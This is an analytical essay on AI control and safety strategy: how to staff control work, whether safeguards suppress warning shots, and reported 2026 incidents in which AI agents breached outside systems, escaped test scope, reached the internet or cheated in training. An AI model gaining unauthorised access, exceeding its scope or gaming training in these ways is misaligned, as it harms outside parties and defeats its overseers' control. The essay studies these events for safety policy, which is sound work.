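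Early preparation matters most for work that AI can't speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the time to think about the same decisions. Institutional procedures also take time. In the US, the meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A similar delay would take up most of a five-week control window. Beforehand, a company can agree who may halt a training run, and a government can pass a law that lets inspectors into data centres.

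### What a developer should prepare

Josh Clymer's plan for a responsible company puts most safety resources into preparation until AI greatly speeds up AI research. Its priorities for that period are very strong security, preparing to get safety research from AI systems, and raising awareness of the risks. The first two take a long time to build and remain useful across models. Raising awareness is close to what Ord calls setting direction, and it can help bring in resources for everything else.

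The plan depends on a company noticing when the time to prepare is over, and Anthropic's experience suggests this is difficult. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to make its AI much harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, by the time AI has sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the main acceleration threshold as well (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

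A company that ties its safeguards to a capability threshold may not learn that it has crossed the threshold until after the safeguards were due. METR needed 11 weeks to find out how fast Anthropic was moving, and a company moving at double speed would make about five months of progress at the old rate in that time. Safeguards that take a long time to build therefore need an earlier trigger or a fixed date.

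Mark Xu argues for moving alignment researchers to control mostly because he thinks control is tractable and neglected. He also thinks control may be easier for AI systems to automate, and easier to do during "crunch time", the last hurried months before AI becomes very powerful. This could be a reason not to move people now. If AI can design good monitors in a few weeks when the company needs them, people could spend the preceding years on work that AI can't do so quickly. The company would still need to build the infrastructure and find some way to trust monitors designed by a system that might be scheming.

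Greenblatt and Shlegeris had made a similar recommendation about how to assign people. If a company has two safety teams and one is much more competent, they wrote, the better team should work on control and the other on reducing the chance that the next model schemes. A critic objected that most research helps with both, so the choice makes sense only when a company is deciding which plan to implement. One of the two replied that they had been thinking of a company that expects dangerously powerful AI within about a year. For research in the years before that, he suggested that perhaps 20% of all safety work, and 30% of the safety work inside AI companies, should go to forms of control that don't depend on understanding a model's internals.

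By those figures, the team of 100 would put about 30 people on such control work while dangerous systems still seem several years away. If the head of the team accepts the AI Futures Project's new dates, the condition for putting the best people on control is already close to being met, but it probably isn't if they accept Ord's.

### If only ten people care

The company Clymer describes has leaders who want to prepare. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers a company where about ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment and the leadership mostly isn't. He finds it "scarily plausible" that a company like this will lead the field, or be one of several at the front. The ten employees have little political capital, and they can keep a safeguard in place only as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate the safeguard than to fire them.

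Their safeguards therefore have to require few resources and not interfere with anyone else's work. If a measure slows down another team, the company will drop it. A complicated monitor can still work if the ten run all of it themselves, so Shlegeris is more enthusiastic about research into control techniques that a single team can operate. Outsiders can help by doing that research now, because far more worried people will be outside the company than inside.

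The right kind of outside help depends on the competition between companies. If one careless company is well ahead, more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and let people elsewhere do research for general use.

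Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, which several commenters thought far too generous. One critic would start from 1%, the ten's share of 1,000 researchers, and reduce it to about 0.3% because the company would value their work less than its other research. The critic thought they could still do useful safety work with that amount, but that almost anything useful would make someone's work harder. The main exception was monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact, especially if the same analysis produced information the company wanted.

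Other commenters pointed to dangers that no technique would remove. The company might stop information from passing between teams, do its most important work in a small secret group, or avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes leaders who would slow down for months, so these ten could take almost none of its later steps. They can prepare by getting a monitor working, drawing up a short list of requests the company could easily grant, and building good relations with the engineers whose systems they need to watch. If an incident alarms the company, they may also get a chance to ask for more.

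### Research that nobody can rush

People who favour long-term alignment theory draw the opposite conclusion from the argument about crunch time. They say that if AI can quickly produce monitors, tests and code, human researchers should spend the remaining years on work that AI can't speed up. They see theory as the obvious candidate, given Nate Soares's claim that some alignment research is serial. Wei Dai, a critic of Xu's proposal, also thinks alignment includes philosophically confusing questions whose answers are hard to check, so people can't rely on a controlled but untrustworthy AI to answer them. He expects companies to use such systems to control still stronger ones, making the situation more fragile with each generation.

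A defender of control answered that a lot of helpful alignment work doesn't depend on those questions. The aim could be to hand off safely to systems better than top human experts, which could then take on the philosophy. Ordinary experiments, done with enormous amounts of AI labour, might cut the risk of failing at this to a quarter. Xu would put off as many of the confusing questions as possible until after the dangerous period, though he spends most of his time on an Alignment Research Center agenda that he hopes might solve the whole problem.

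As in the worked example, starting late matters only if the systems arrive between the date an early start would have finished and the date a late one would. Suppose a theoretical programme takes 15 years (an invented figure) and nothing can shorten it. If it began now, it would finish in late 2041, and a year's delay would matter only if the systems arrived in the following 12 months. Under a forecast as broad as Ord's, that delay would lower the programme's chance of finishing in time by roughly two percentage points, compared with 20 for the safeguard. Under the AI Futures Project's dates, the reduction would be close to zero unless a long halt delayed the systems.

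But if a finished theory removed most of the danger from superintelligence and the safeguard only made the early systems somewhat safer, two points for the theory could be worth as much as 20 for the safeguard. Even an unfinished theory could be useful, which the calculation ignores. Fast AI researchers might complete the last ten years of work in months if people had already asked the right questions, and theorists who had spent years on the problem would be among the few people able to tell a real solution from a plausible mistake. Even a company that expects human-level systems next year therefore has reason to keep a small group on theory, since it couldn't train their replacements in time.

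## Do safeguards prevent the warnings that would prompt a slowdown?

A company's safeguards might prevent an incident that would have persuaded people to slow down AI development. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made this argument in his early 2025 essay *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. If he is right, successful control could leave the world worse off.

### The argument and Greenblatt's reply

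Kulveit thinks control matters little if alignment is going well. If it is going badly, he expects the first misaligned systems that try to seize power to fail even without control, because governments and other institutions already resist anyone who tries. A failed attempt would be a warning shot, a public incident that does real damage but that humanity survives, and people would start to take the danger seriously. If control let the company stop the attempt first, it would put out a bland statement that its safety systems had worked, and few people outside would be alarmed until systems were too capable to contain.

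Control could lower people's overall chance of survival if it made a slowdown much less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a misaligned system makes one serious attempt to cause harm. Without control, the attempt has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it doesn't, it alarms the public and has a 30% chance of bringing a long slowdown. People then have an 80% chance of surviving the later danger if there is a slowdown and a 40% chance if there isn't, so their overall chance of survival is 46.8%. With perfect control over this system, nobody dies in the attempt, but if news of it has only a 5% chance of bringing a slowdown, the overall chance of survival falls to 42%.

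Control does better in this example if a caught attempt has more than a 17% chance of bringing a slowdown. Even if caught attempts persuade nobody, control still does better if the public incident has less than an 11% chance of bringing one. Kulveit's argument therefore requires public incidents to be fairly persuasive, and much more persuasive than caught attempts.

Greenblatt replied by asking whether Kulveit would also want developers to publish the weights of AGI, the numbers that make up the trained model. By Kulveit's reasoning, this should be better than having the AGI escape, because it would cause alarming harm and also help outside researchers. Greenblatt thought this view was consistent, but he expected that publishing the weights would lead to a very large number of deaths. It would probably also make takeover more likely by weakening humanity, and a slowdown would hardly be possible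 once anyone could run AI that automates AI research. Someone who finds this too dangerous might hope instead for a warning from weaker systems that behave in strange but fairly harmless ways. Greenblatt pointed out that they should still want control to prevent escapes and unauthorised copies.

Defenders of control also argue that catching a system in a serious attempt is a warning, and a much safer one. The company could show others a record of what the system did. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris's own group had considered how easily a company might keep using a model it had caught. One commenter expected security officials to show little concern if a company said a model had copied itself and staff had fixed the problem. The commenter thought officials would worry more about an AI that could design new weapons or break into critical infrastructure, even though such capabilities may reveal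 little about misalignment.

Another objection is that alignment research on current models also prevents small incidents, so Kulveit's argument would count against much of that research too. A sceptic of control partly accepted this, but thought alignment work was more likely than control to also make progress on the underlying problem. Control could either give people time to solve that problem or hide it from them, and the sceptic did not predict which.

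### What the 2026 incidents held up

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

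OpenAI then paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The breach was one reason for caution that month, and OpenAI's worries about Astra's hacking abilities were another.

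Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and for several weeks paused the riskier environments in which it trains unreleased models. By 31 August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them or install a better monitor.

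The third event came in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, then resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to repair weaknesses its own agents had found. The company also cut off internet access during training. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later. By then, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in its internal systems, based on a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

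In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it skipped one release but continued the series.

| Event | What the company held up | For how long | What followed |
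|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, July | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Both went ahead |
| Anthropic discloses three incidents, July | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Up to several weeks | Tests and most training resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
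| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in OpenAI's tests, September | Public release planned for October | No date given | OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff to security began in early April, before any of this became public. It was part of a company-wide effort to improve defences, which Anthropic started because its Mythos model had become a likely target for skilled attackers and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its monitoring. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

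This episode shows that missing safeguards can slow development even without a public incident, and that reassigning people in a hurry leaves gaps. Anthropic says the effort did not cover the company's evaluations, especially those that outside testers ran, and the July incidents happened in those evaluations.

### Which warnings led to action?

The best support for Kulveit's argument is what happened inside OpenAI before July. CyberScoop, citing the company's technical report, reported that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs of it and failed to act on others. OpenAI slowed down only after another company had been breached.

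The same breach also led to the discovery of incidents at Anthropic. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, the earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

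But these cases are a poor test of what happens when control works. Both companies had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the barriers that should have kept the tests away from real systems failed. Before the breach, OpenAI had neither stopped the behaviour nor responded properly to the signs of it. After OpenAI's warning, Anthropic could find its own earlier incidents only because it had kept logs of what its models did, which is a basic part of control.

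Companies have acted on warnings from their own checks in several cases. In February, Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, after flawed environments had begun to appear faster than its reviewers could handle them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic acted in both cases without anyone outside the company having been harmed, though neither case involved an attempted takeover. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also followed problems that did little or no known damage outside the company, but OpenAI may have reacted so strongly because of what happened in July.

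Kulveit's prediction about bland statements was less accurate. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the July breach and let METR and Redwood Research publish 91 pages of their own. But Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour went back to May. OpenAI's statement on resuming training in October was closer to what Kulveit expected because, although it listed many weaknesses, it also presented the exercise as evidence for the existing protections. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is impossible to tell whether it would have been as open if Hugging Face hadn't gone public first.

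### The political response

By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for AI companies to coordinate on the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face breach a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

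Amodei thought people could easily dismiss the breach because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. He feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought an "extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He said he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

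Washington moved more slowly. In mid-September some House Democrats asked to delay the congressional recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Congress was making no progress. Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself and objected to anything that might hold it back. He has said repeatedly that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*.

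The Democrats took control of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the danger from misaligned AI with complaints about electricity bills and land, so the result is little evidence of whether the July breach changed any votes. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

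By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced systems, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before any advanced model is released. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group, Irreplaceable, has started a campaign to halt all frontier development. The White House gave companies until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

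None of this is law yet. Even with their new majorities, the Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto.

The companies have gone further on their own, though not by much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law limiting how soon a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic will start with 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that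 no incident had prompted the delay. This planned delay was as long as any delay that the summer's breaches produced.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost lost for words. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would follow once AI was improving itself. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between one year and 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei had asked for in September. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can keep using its older models for the same research during each wait.

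Outside evaluators could at least check whether companies keep such promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks the access has fallen short of what the companies agreed to, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result.

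### Would weaker control have bought years?

The incidents delayed particular training runs and tests by between 11 days and several weeks. They may also have made a much longer delay politically more likely, though the political response had many other causes, including faster AI progress, fears about jobs and a scandal over Nvidia's links to China. The cases in the table are closer to one shock with several consequences than to four independent warnings. Anthropic looked for its incidents because of OpenAI's, and OpenAI had just been through the events of July when it made its September decisions.

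The pauses did not stop all progress either, because OpenAI moved most of the computing power freed by its August restrictions to its other models. A pause at one company also gives the world no extra time if its competitors continue.

The small model used earlier can help estimate how much delay would justify weaker safeguards. With a one-year limit, the chance of success was 25.6%. If weaker safeguards doubled the yearly hazard from the company's own systems, from 0.10 to 0.20, the chance would fall to 23.2%. If the resulting alarm added a year for everyone, it would rise to 32.6%. The weaker safeguards would therefore need about a one in four chance of producing that extra year to keep the overall chance of success at 25.6%. If a government added the same year by law and the original safeguards stayed in place, the chance of success would be 39.8%.

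One in four isn't an absurd figure, and someone who expects the July breach to lead to strict laws in 2027 might put the chance higher. But more than four months after the breach, and despite similar incidents at several companies, the United States had only a voluntary accord and three proposals. A more destructive incident might have prompted a stronger response, but it would also have been more dangerous. Kulveit's case depends on incidents large enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, and no incident in 2026 was that size.

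People who want a warning to lead to action can also get some of the same effect without leaving a system unguarded. They can agree beforehand what a company must disclose, who should investigate and which measures governments should adopt. Very few people were working on this before the summer. Better preparation would make both public incidents and caught attempts more persuasive.

### Making safeguards a condition of training

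OpenAI has proposed a rule that could slow development even without an incident. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers can't yet be as rigorous as those industries, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

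The documentation would cover three things: how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The last two are control. A Chinese account of the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

- Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the people running the training have to answer it.
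- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for stopping every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.
- After a serious incident, the company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings once the investigation is over.

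Under a rule like this, a company with poor safeguards has to wait, and control research shortens the wait. This reverses Kulveit's argument that better control removes a reason to slow down by preventing accidents. The company would have to slow down because evidence was missing, which reviewers can see before anyone gets hurt. The duty to publish would also make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an attempt it had stopped.

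The rule's weakness is that the reviewers work for OpenAI, and they may be judging its case when a competitor is about to overtake it. Three vetoes also offer less protection than they seem to. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, at least one would notice it about 66% of the time. If all three relied on the same tests and summary, the chance that any of them noticed it could be close to 30%.

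The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says it relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

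Amodei has suggested a similar condition for the whole industry. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model reached a set level of capability, the company would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. The bills in Congress would give the final decision to a regulator, who wouldn't lose money by refusing. That would be a firmer condition than OpenAI's, provided the regulator had enough experts to recognise a weak case.

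Any of these rules would change the choice facing the head of the team of 100. If missing safeguards can delay a training run, the people who want the run to start have their own reason to pay for monitors and secure servers, so more of the 100 could work on alignment. But the people paying would want safeguards just good enough to pass the review, so some of the 100 would still have to find out whether they would stop a system that was trying to defeat them.
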